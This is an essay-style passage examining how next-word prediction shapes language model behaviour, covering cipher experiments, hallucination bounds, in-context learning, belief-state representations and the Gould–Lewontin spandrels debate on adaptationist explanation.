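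Input probability had a large effect on GPT-4's recall of birthdays, as McCoy and colleagues had also predicted. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned people and 23% of the least mentioned. For example, it was right about the singer Carrie Underwood but wrong about Jacques Hanegraaf. The result is unsurprising, but it shows that the analysis can predict large effects as well as small ones.

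Word reversal also helps address the concern that GPT-4 may have decoded rot-13 better than it encoded it only because it had more practice at decoding. Like rot-13, reversing a list of words is its own inverse. GPT-4 turned 97% of reversed sentences back into ordinary ones but correctly reversed only 86% of ordinary sentences. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 74% and 46%. Unequal practice seems a less likely explanation here, since people don't commonly publish reversed sentences followed by their solutions.

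### Familiar rules and altered ones

At about the same time, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern using different tasks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, they took eleven tasks that models could do and changed one of the rules in each. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62, but the method of adding and carrying stays the same. A model that had learned the general method should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10.

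GPT-4 did much worse in the unfamiliar bases, even when prompted to think step by step. Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt helped a lot.

| Base | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |

When given no examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are more common, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. How often a base appears in text therefore seems to matter more than how much it resembles base 10.

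Wu and colleagues used easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check whether GPT-4 understood the altered rules, since misunderstanding them could also explain its failures. GPT-4 answered 90% of those questions correctly. In chess, it answered all the check questions correctly but did poorly on the main task, which was to judge whether an opening was legal. It scored 87.8% on that task under normal rules but 53.6% when the knights and bishops had swapped starting places, where guessing would give 50%.

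Wu and colleagues concede that the altered tasks may be inherently harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, sums in base 9 are longer on average, and recalling a melody in a new key may require recalling it in the usual key and then transposing it. Wu and colleagues also did not measure how often each version of a task occurs in text. Google's PaLM-2 located objects better when north and south were swapped (95%, against 84% normally), and they suggest this is because its training data included plotting software that draws the vertical axis upside down. This explanation is a guess without a count of how often such axes occur in training text.

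McCoy and colleagues regard the results of *Reasoning or Reciting?* as a special case of their prediction about task probability, and the two studies support each other on that point. *Reasoning or Reciting?* did not test their prediction about output probability.

### Writing out the steps

McCoy and colleagues' main tests all used plain requests, but models often do better when they write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought"). In Prabhakar and colleagues' cipher experiments, described above, GPT-4 failed on most shifts without written steps and averaged 32% accuracy with them.

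Output probability still affected accuracy. For a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the likely words and 26% of the unlikely strings; for a shift of 4, it decoded 53% and 8%. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. In a regression on GPT-4's answers, output probability and how common the shift was had strong effects, but input probability had no significant effect, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted.

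The regression also showed an effect unrelated to text probability. Decoding a letter with a shift of $n$ takes $n$ steps backwards or $26-n$ steps forwards, so the shortest route has $\min(n, 26-n)$ steps. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered as the shift approached 25, as one would expect if every step carried some risk of a mistake. A shift of 13 requires the most steps, but accuracy jumped there because that shift is so common. For shifts of 20 to 23, many of the wrong letters were ones GPT-4 would have reached by counting the right number of places in the wrong direction.

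Difficulty therefore matters too, but the original tests could hardly have shown this because nearly all of GPT-4's scores on rare shifts were close to zero. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 was trained to predict text might expect its errors to favour common words, but wouldn't expect it to confuse 20 steps forward with 20 steps back. Prabhakar and colleagues describe GPT-4 as reasoning noisily, influenced by both memory and probability, which seems more accurate than describing it as purely memorising or purely reasoning.

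### A model trained to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with a chain of thought. McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their tests on it. They had no firm prediction. The new training might have removed the effects seen in earlier models, but o1 had probably also been trained extensively on next-word prediction.

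On ciphers, o1 decoded 92% of the sentences in the most likely set and 47% in the least likely. It also did better on likely answers in Pig Latin, article swapping and reversal. McCoy and colleagues used the length of o1's chain of thought as a second measure of difficulty, since OpenAI hid the text from users but reported the number of tokens. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

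The effects of task probability were much weaker. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of the tasks. It formed 100% of first-letter acronyms correctly and 99.9% of second-letter ones, while GPT-4 had formed 3% of the second-letter ones correctly. Scores this high left little room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with *i*, o1 was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also did better on shift ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but only when the decoded sentences were odd or scrambled.

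o1 used far more tokens on the rare version in two of the five pairs of tasks, the rare cipher and second-letter acronyms. For Pig Latin, linear functions and the original sorting task, it used almost the same number for both versions. The token counts deserve more weight than the equal accuracies, because two tasks of different difficulty can both reach 100% accuracy, whereas token counts have no such ceiling. Neither accuracy nor token count suggests that the rare versions of Pig Latin and linear functions were harder for o1.

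### Later models

A search of research preprints found no repeat of the output-probability tests on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), is about writing better prompts, and it used Prabhakar and colleagues' ciphers as one of its tests, with models from 2024 and early 2025. When the prompt simply asked for step-by-step reasoning, the largest Llama 3.1 model decoded 44.2% of words across all 25 shifts and GPT-4o decoded 79.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, decoded 98.4% at its highest effort setting. It made only about ten errors in 625 words, so rare shifts can't have been much harder overall than common ones. But *Strategy-Induct* used only words from the most likely group, so it didn't test whether o3-mini still had more trouble with unlikely answers.

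*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) also used shift ciphers. In one of its examples, GPT-4o decoded a message correctly after writing out every letter, but got the encoding task wrong when it answered without any steps. A difference in accuracy between the two tasks may therefore come from how much a model writes before it answers, rather than from the probability of the text.

### What a shrinking gap means

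As models improved, some of the gaps that McCoy and colleagues had found shrank or disappeared. They don't count this against their explanation, arguing that any setting with the predicted difference supports it, even if a model scores perfectly in other settings. Taken literally, that standard is too generous, since it would let them collect the settings where the gap appears and ignore the rest. The test described earlier, on models that make a reasonable number of errors, is fairer.

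There is a good mathematical reason not to read much into a small gap near 100%. A better model extracts more from the input, which raises its accuracy on every kind of answer, even if the prior has as much influence as before. Suppose that the odds of being right are always seven times as high for likely answers as for unlikely ones:

| Accuracy on unlikely answers | Accuracy on likely answers | Gap in percentage points |
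|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.8% | 33.8 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 37.5 |
| 90% | 98.4% | 8.4 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

The gap almost disappears in the last row, although the advantage of likely answers, measured in odds, hasn't changed at all.

On rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of high-probability sentences correctly and 13% of low-probability ones. These correspond to odds of 1.04 and 0.15, a ratio of about 7. For o1, accuracies of 92% and 47% correspond to odds of 11.5 and 0.89, a ratio of about 13. With only 100 sentences in each set, the difference between the two ratios could easily be chance, but there is no sign that output probability mattered less to o1 than to GPT-4 on this task. The gap in accuracy was also slightly larger for o1, at 45 percentage points instead of 38, although o1 made fewer errors overall.

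The same defence, that high scores hid the effect, works less well for task probability. The effect did return when McCoy and colleagues made sorting and ciphers harder. But they did not make Pig Latin or the linear functions harder, and the token counts for those tasks provide no evidence of a hidden effect. For o1, the evidence therefore supports the prediction about output probability well, but the one about task probability only partly.

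A shrinking gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely text can't confirm the explanation, because any source of difficulty, including unlikely text, long lists or counting in the wrong direction, stops causing errors once a model is good enough. McCoy and colleagues read both o1's improvement and its remaining weakness as consistent with their approach, since o1's training had rewarded reasoning as well as prediction. Only the remaining weakness supports their approach, since it might have disappeared, while nearly any explanation of these errors would lead us to expect the improvement.

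As models become more accurate, text probability explains less of their behaviour. It accounted for a large part of GPT-4's behaviour on cipher tasks. If a model decodes 98% of words correctly, text probability can explain at most which 2% it gets wrong, and testing this requires ciphers on which the model still makes errors.

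## What an ideal predictor would do: false answers, learning from context and internal representations

The cipher experiments tested a claim about where networks fall short of ideal prediction. Researchers have also used probability theory to derive the consequences of good prediction. These derivations give numbers or shapes that anyone can compare with a trained network, so they can be proved wrong in ways that a loose verbal argument can't. The best-developed ones concern false answers to factual questions, learning from examples in a prompt, and the information a network holds about the text so far.

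### Facts that appear once in training

Language models sometimes give specific, plausible answers that are false, called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already argued that pretraining leads to such errors even when every statement in the training text is true. Their proof covers arbitrary facts, such as someone's birthday or what they ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts.

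Suppose questions about birthdays are always answered with a date in the training text, but one person's birthday never appears there. The model minimises its expected loss by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 5.9 nats whichever date is right. If it instead put 99% on "I don't know" and spread the rest evenly over the dates, its loss would be 10.5 nats. The training objective therefore favours naming a date, even though 364 of the 365 dates are wrong.

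Adding some "I don't know" answers to the training text wouldn't solve this. The model would learn to give that answer about as often as writers do. But writers give it when they lack the information, and the model may lack information on different questions.

A classical method due to Alan Turing estimates how often a model will meet a fact missing from its training text, using only that text. Suppose the text contains ten birthday statements: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two obscure people. If you remove a statement at random, there is a two in ten chance that no statement about that person remains. So roughly 20% of further birthday statements should concern people the text hasn't covered. This fraction, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, is called the singleton rate.

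Kalai and colleagues turned the estimate into a lower bound on errors that allows for questions and for "I don't know" answers. In their simplified setting, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate, $N$ the number of training examples, and $E$ the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain, and a model is similarly calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. $\delta$ compares the share of the model's output made up of answers to which it gives a probability above $1/E$ with the share of the real text made up of those same answers.

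Pretraining should make $\delta$ small. If the two shares differed, the model could lower its loss by scaling all those probabilities up or down. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the loss under such scaling, which is zero when the loss is at a minimum.

With a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the formula gives these values for birthdays:

| Training examples | Minimum rate of false answers |
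|---|---|
| 100,000 | no minimum (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The bound is uninformative for small collections and close to the singleton rate for large ones. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the bound. With 100 million examples, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1%.

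The bound rests on the argument that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model can be used to classify statements by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of possible false statements. If this method misclassifies a share $m$ of a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen false ones, the model's rate of false output is at least about $2m$. When the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model can't distinguish the true date from the others, so $m$ is close to one half and nearly every answer is false.

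Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that an ideal predictor, one that perfectly matched the distribution of error-free text, would never produce a falsehood but would need infinite data. The bound describes the best calibrated predictor that anyone can learn from a finite sample. As with the ciphers, the objective explains the errors only together with a limit on learning, which here is the amount of training text rather than the size of the network. The proof does not depend on the order of prediction, so a diffusion model that fitted the distribution of text equally well would have the same minimum error rate.

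### Tests of the bound and gaps in it

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on sets of 10,000 film facts. They varied the singleton rate, the share of facts seen once, from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated. The rate of false statements rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. When every fact appears once, the bound permits a rate as low as 50% only if miscalibration is large, and miscalibration did rise along with the singleton rate.

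Miao and Kearns also tested the miscalibration term, using small transformers fine-tuned on invented biographies. Late in the training of one model, T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. This made the model overconfident about those examples and cut its false statements by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition made false statements more common, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Both results are consistent with a lower bound, because miscalibration allows a lower error rate but doesn't guarantee one. The size of the effects varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not strictly check the inequality, so their experiments support the predicted direction better than the predicted numbers.

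The proof also relies on an unusual definition of truth. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. The framework also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, almost all the probability a model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. Das and Srivastava prove that this is enough to make false output very likely, whether or not the model is calibrated. In this framework, a model can therefore avoid falsehoods only by repeating what it has read or declining to answer.

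That is reasonable for birthdays but not for most knowledge. For example, someone who has read that a shop opened in Lyon can infer that it opened in France. Kalai and Vempala accept this limit and find no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic, where it can learn a rule, or on facts that the training text repeats.

The second exemption is awkward because it covers one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Models have often invented books, articles and court cases, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing such cases. Yet real publications usually appear in many places, including catalogues and their authors' web pages, so few should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited network capacity may be responsible for the invented references. If so, the singleton argument explains invented birthdays much better than invented references.

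### Grading and the spread between models

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues separately argue that models kept guessing because most tests reward it. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while declining to answer scores zero. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

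They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a stated level of confidence. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

so answering pays only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.75, for instance, a wrong answer costs three points.

In their 2026 article, they tested this on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 factual questions. In one version, each model answered twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This check reduced both errors and correct answers, so the version with it scored lower under ordinary grading. When the instructions stated the penalty for errors, the version with the check scored higher for every model at every penalty. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check,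 so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows what the tests reward, but evidence about developers is still needed to show that they chose guessing models because of the tests.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, made a similar complaint about grading when it introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. One of its measures is a guessing rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists far lower rates for Google's models, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

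All of these models began with next-word prediction, so the pretraining objective can't explain why one guesses over ten times as often as another. This difference doesn't contradict the bound, because Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. Later training can remove that inevitability by making a model less calibrated, as reinforcement learning did to GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The difference is also hard to explain by grading, because developers compete on much the same public tests, which should push all their models towards guessing. Differences in post-training are a more likely cause, but neither derivation predicts what those would be.

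### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. This ability, called in-context learning, surprised researchers because nobody had explicitly trained models for it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) derives it from next-word prediction and the assumption that each document keeps to a hidden theme, or concept. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the same inference should work on them.

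In symbols, a predictor that does this weighs each concept $c$ by its probability given the prompt:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt}) \, P(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose that some documents match countries with their capitals, and four times as many match them with their largest cities. Suppose also that writers of both kinds get an entry right 90% of the time and otherwise give the other city. A prompt lists "Turkey: Ankara", "Brazil: Brasília" and "Canada: Ottawa", and then "Australia:". Each example is nine times as likely in a list of capitals, so the prediction changes quickly:

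| Examples read | Probability that the list is of capitals | Probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 90% |

Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts and trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on it. Both learned from examples in the prompt, which supports the idea that the structure of the text matters more for this ability than the architecture. However, larger models learned better from examples than smaller ones even when their pretraining loss was the same, and the training objective alone can't explain that difference.

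The order of the examples also affected the results, though it makes no difference in the calculation above, where the same three factors always give the same product. Other evidence also suggests that large models are not exact Bayesian reasoners. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes research showing that they violate the martingale property. When the order of the data carries no information, this property requires that a Bayesian learner's predictions not drift in a foreseeable direction as it generates more data from them. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's estimates of the probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't systematically fail to add up to 1.

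Ku and colleagues still consider the Bayesian ideal useful, because departures from it show which behaviour has to be explained by the model's algorithm or its parts. This is a sensible use of an ideal, but it means a mismatch no longer counts against the theory. To test the theory, researchers have to state beforehand how close the match should be, or compare several ideals to see which fits best.

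### Memorising and generalising

Experiments with artificial data make such comparisons possible. For example, one could train a model only on sequences of tosses from two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time, and then give it 100 tosses with 60 heads. A memorising predictor, which allows only for the two training coins, assigns almost all the probability to the second coin and so gives heads a probability of 80%. A generalising predictor, which allows for any coin, gives about 60%. The memorising predictor is right if the coin is from the training data, but the generalising one does better on a new coin.

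*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses a richer version of this test. The training sequences come from a fixed number of random processes in which each symbol depends only on the previous one. The paper compares the network with four Bayesian predictors. Two infer which training process produced the sequence, and two estimate the pattern from the sequence alone. Each group has one predictor that uses only how often each symbol occurs and one that uses pairs of neighbouring symbols. During training, the network's loss fell in steps, with plateaus near the losses calculated for particular predictors. Those calculations don't depend on the network, so the plateaus could easily have been elsewhere.

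The objective favours the memoriser on the training data, which contains no coins or processes other than the ones it memorised. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that, for a given variety of training tasks, a model that trains for long enough at first resembles the generaliser more closely and later the memoriser, so in this setting the network generalises before it reaches the optimum.

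*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found a similar reversal in networks trained on data they could predict correctly either by using examples in the context or by storing the answers in their parameters. In-context learning appeared first, then faded as the networks came to rely on stored answers, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

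These results limit what "next-word prediction rewards in-context learning" can explain. The ability appeared and then disappeared while the objective stayed the same, so an explanation must also include how long training lasted and what else would have lowered the loss. Singh and colleagues trained their networks on artificial data designed to allow both in-context learning and memorising. A large language model trains on far more varied text, much of which appears only a few times, so memorising may never take over.

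### What a good predictor has to keep track of

The objective can also lead to predictions about a network's internal states. To predict the next toss of an unfamiliar coin, you need only the number of heads and the number of tosses so far. The order adds nothing. Statisticians call such a summary a predictive sufficient statistic: it keeps everything in the past that helps to predict the future. If $T$ is the summary, then

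$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n) = P(x_{n+1} \mid T(x_1, \ldots, x_n)).$$

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, argue that a left-to-right model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents the text so far, should correspond to this summary. They tested the idea with probes, small separate models trained to read a chosen quantity from those numbers. In artificial data where the researchers could calculate the right summary, the probes recovered it, including for data unlike the training examples, and did so more easily than they recovered related quantities. That comparison is important because a large set of numbers contains traces of many things, so we would learn little about the objective if the probes recovered every quantity equally well.

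One prediction concerns processes with hidden states. Suppose a process is always in one of three states, A, B or C, and an observer sees only the symbols it produces. The observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. After each new symbol, the observer updates this belief by Bayes' rule, which moves the point. For example, suppose state A produces the symbol "x" 80% of the time, while B and C each produce it 10% of the time. At each step, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time and otherwise moves to either of the others with equal probability.

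| Stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any symbol | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After seeing "x" | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| After the state may have changed | 73% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| After a second "x" | 95.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Other sequences lead to other points. For some processes, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a test with one such process, Mess3. The fractal was calculated from the process alone, without looking at a network. A transformer was then trained on symbols from the process. A two-dimensional projection of its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, closely resembled the calculated fractal.

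The fractal is a much riskier prediction than the general claim that a good predictor must keep track of its situation. Almost any internal pattern could be said to support the general claim once it was found, but hardly any other pattern would have matched the fractal. Some of the match could be due to chance, because the test involved looking for the flat projection that fitted best. But the match also went with a lower loss, as it should if the pattern helps with prediction.

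The objective doesn't strictly require the whole pattern. Two beliefs can imply the same probabilities for the next symbol and differ only about later ones, and a network could then predict the next symbol perfectly without telling them apart. Concluding that a network represents the full belief because it predicts the next symbol well therefore requires a further assumption about how networks learn. Finding the information in a network also doesn't mean the network uses it, as BERT's mistakes with singular and plural verbs showed.

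Ordinary language is harder to test, because nobody can list its hidden states or calculate the right summary. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested for one part of that summary, the mixture of topics in a document. They estimated this mixture with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and found that large language models' embeddings encode it. This is a weaker test than the fractal, because a document's topics obviously help to predict its words, and many accounts of language models would lead us to expect the same result.

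## Adaptations, by-products and the spandrels critique

Evolutionary biologists also explain a trait by what it is good for, so they have argued for decades about evidence that fits too many explanations. The best-known criticism of explaining traits this way came from two evolutionary biologists, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin.

### The mosaics and the arches

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) begins with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. Its central dome rests on round arches, and where two arches meet they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water into the narrowing corner. A dome on round arches necessarily leaves such spaces, and the artists made use of them, but the pictures fit so well that a visitor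 might think the builders made the spaces to hold them.

In biology, an adaptation is a trait that exists because natural selection favoured what it does. A by-product, or spandrel, exists because it comes with something else. By-products can be useful, so usefulness doesn't show that a trait is an adaptation. A museum label suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help it get up. Even if it did, that wouldn't explain why the legs were so small. Gould and Lewontin think they probably shrank as a side effect of changes in the growth of the head and hind legs.

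Gould and Lewontin considered natural selection the most important cause of evolution, but they objected to how biologists applied it. They described biologists dividing an organism into traits and explaining each as the best design for some purpose. If a trait fell short, the biologists called it a compromise with other traits and still considered the organism as a whole well designed.

Dividing an organism into traits can itself be a mistake. The chin looks like a separate trait, but it results from how two regions of the jaw grow relative to each other. Biologists who treated it as a separate trait explained its origin in the opposite way to the explanation biologists now generally favour.

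Gould and Lewontin also criticise biologists for continuing to assume that a trait has a purpose after their explanation of it fails. Biologists once explained the zigzag edges of some shells as a way to strengthen them, and later as a sieve to keep out large particles. The newer explanation may be right, but the failure of the first was no reason to assume that the edges had some other purpose. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, was sure that every detail of a land snail's shape and colour was useful. If nobody could see how, he blamed our ignorance of the snail's surroundings.

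Gould and Lewontin's main example is a study of mountain bluebirds by the biologist David Barash. While the resident males of two nests were away, Barash placed a stuffed male nearby, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked both the stuffed bird and their own mates. Later they attacked the stuffed bird less and hardly attacked their mates. Barash concluded that males guard against raising another male's young, a danger that passes once the eggs are laid. But the males had seen the same stuffed bird before and may have recognised it as a fake. Gould and Lewontin point out that Barash could have checked this by showing a male the stuffed bird for the first time after the eggs appeared.

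Other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, and those males never attacked their mates. The researchers suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in this species, so males had to be more tolerant, and concluded that both studies agreed with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin ask what good a theory is if no careful study can contradict it.

An explanation by purpose can be clearly refuted if it makes a specific claim. The philosopher Herbert Spencer once told Francis Galton, who studied fingerprints, that the ridges on our fingers must be there to protect the openings of the sweat glands between them. Galton replied that the argument was beautiful, but that the openings are on top of the ridges.

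### Other reasons for a trait to exist

Gould and Lewontin list several alternatives to explaining a trait directly by its purpose, including chance. Most new mutations disappear, even helpful ones, because their few carriers may happen to leave no descendants with the mutation. A mutation with an advantage of $s$ has only about a $2s$ chance of becoming established, so a 1% advantage gives it about a 2% chance.

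A trait can also change because selection acted on another trait connected with it. When experimenters selected mice for body size alone, brain size changed too, with a slope of 0.35 when the logarithm of brain size is plotted against the logarithm of body size. The slope among adults of the same species is typically between 0.2 and 0.4, so this pattern probably doesn't need to be explained by what brains are for.

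Good fit to an environment doesn't always come from selection, either. Some sponges and corals suit the currents they live in because the current shapes them as they grow. And when selection does act, several solutions may work equally well. On windy coasts, the West Indian land snail *Cerion* usually has a white, thick, squat shell, but its populations produce that shell through 12 combinations of growth patterns. A population's history explains which combination it has, so asking why that one is best would be a waste of time.

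Organisms can also put existing features to new uses, as the mosaic artists did with the triangles. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, noted that biologists used "adaptation" both for traits that selection built for their present role and for traits that are useful now, whatever their origin. They kept the word for the first meaning and used "exaptation" for a trait that is useful now but arose as an adaptation for something else or as a by-product. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) objects that a change of function needs no new word, because adaptation has always worked on what was already there. Penguins' wings, for example, are older structures that selection modified for swimming.

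The distinction between adaptations and by-products is useful for language models. McCoy and colleagues compare the models' failures with human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs. Two of the tasks they tested also illustrate the distinction. Puzzle forums contain rot-13, so training rewarded models directly for decoding it. But McCoy and colleagues invented Boar Etruscan, so any success GPT-4 had with it must come from abilities that training rewarded for other reasons.

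### Replies from biologists and philosophers

Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, defended the search for purposes by pointing to its results. He credited every advance in physiology for centuries to asking what an organ does (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2001, *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*). "Every" is surely too strong, but his argument only requires that the question has often led to advances. Gould and Lewontin could accept that it has and still object, because a question that leads to discoveries can also tempt people to accept answers too easily.

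Another reply concerns optimality models, which calculate the best behaviour for an animal in given circumstances. Godfrey-Smith, who also cites a 1990 paper by Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker, reports that the biologist John Maynard Smith thought people could use these models without believing that nature always finds the optimum, as long as organisms are fairly well adapted. On this view, a model tests specific assumptions about the animal's problem, such as what it gains from food and which options it has. If the model's prediction is wrong, the biologist revises those assumptions. This can teach us a lot about the problem an animal faces, but it never tests whether the animal is well adapted, and Gould and Lewontin objected to exactly this kind of unlimited revision.

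In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned the architectural example. He pointed out that the triangles are strictly called pendentives, and that builders can also support a dome in other ways, such as with small arches across the corners. If the builders of St Mark's chose pendentives because they make good surfaces for mosaics, the triangles are there by design. The example would then fail, but Gould and Lewontin's argument works as well with another of their examples, that even if blushing has a purpose, that doesn't explain why blood is red. Dennett's objection is still a useful reminder that anyone who calls a trait an unavoidable by-product has to show that there was no alternative.

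In 1994, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed settling how much natural selection explains by experiment. For each trait, a biologist compares a "censored" model, which includes only selection, with a fuller model that adds factors such as chance, mutation and migration. If the added factors hardly improve the predictions, selection is enough to explain the trait. If this holds for most traits, the general claim about selection is right.

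One can also apply Orzack and Sober's test to language models. In Prabhakar and colleagues' cipher experiments, GPT-4's accuracy depended on the number of steps in a shift as well as on text probability, so text probability was not a sufficient explanation of the errors by this test.

Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected that the test is biased towards selection, because a model that left out selection and kept some other factor might predict just as well. Godfrey-Smith suggests comparing equally complex models instead. He also recommends comparing species. If a species resembles others with a similar way of life more than it resembles its close relatives, selection has outweighed ancestry. Pinyon jays fit this pattern because they found their seeds the way the nutcrackers did rather than the way their close relatives, scrub jays, did.

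Novick points out in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that Orzack and Sober's test can show why a trait won out over the available variants, but not why other variants never appeared. Similarly, a training objective may explain why a language model ended up with one solution instead of another within its reach, but not why those solutions were within reach and others weren't.

### Three claims about training objectives

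Godfrey-Smith argues that biologists often talk past each other because "adaptationism" covers three separate claims. Each has a counterpart for language models.

| Kind of adaptationism | Claim about organisms | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Selection alone is enough to predict most outcomes of evolution | The objective and the training text are enough to predict most of what models do |
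| Explanatory | The apparent design of organisms is the central question of biology, and selection answers it | The models' skill with text is the central thing to explain, and the objective explains it |
| Methodological | Looking for good design is the best way to study organisms | Asking what the objective rewards is the best way to decide what to test |

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and each needs a different kind of support. The empirical claim needs tests like Orzack and Sober's. No experiment can settle the explanatory claim, because it is partly a judgement about which questions matter. The methodological claim depends on whether the approach keeps leading to good discoveries.

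McCoy and colleagues mainly make the methodological claim. They call the approach a useful lens and a source of hypotheses, and they don't expect it to explain every property of a model. Their preprint cites Gould and Lewontin on how explanations by purpose can mislead. They start with the objective for a practical reason. People can ask a model to do almost anything, but researchers can run only so many tests, and tests designed for humans tend to reveal what models and humans have in common. Few people would check whether a model counts 30 letters better than 29 without first considering how often those numbers appear in text.

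They go further in the one-sentence summary that opens the preprint, where they treat knowledge of a model's training as necessary for understanding the model at all. This is closer to the explanatory claim. They also conjecture that pretraining shapes a model more than later training does, which is an empirical claim they don't test.

The preprint also lists eleven "embers of autoregression", including sensitivity to how text divides into tokens, although McCoy and colleagues discuss this under architecture. The list even includes the effect of different prompting techniques on a model's accuracy. If the objective, the text and the architecture all belong to the problem that shaped the model, the explanation could cover almost any failure. Gould and Lewontin worried about this kind of theory. The three predictions about text probability don't depend on the longer list, and they are much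 easier to refute.

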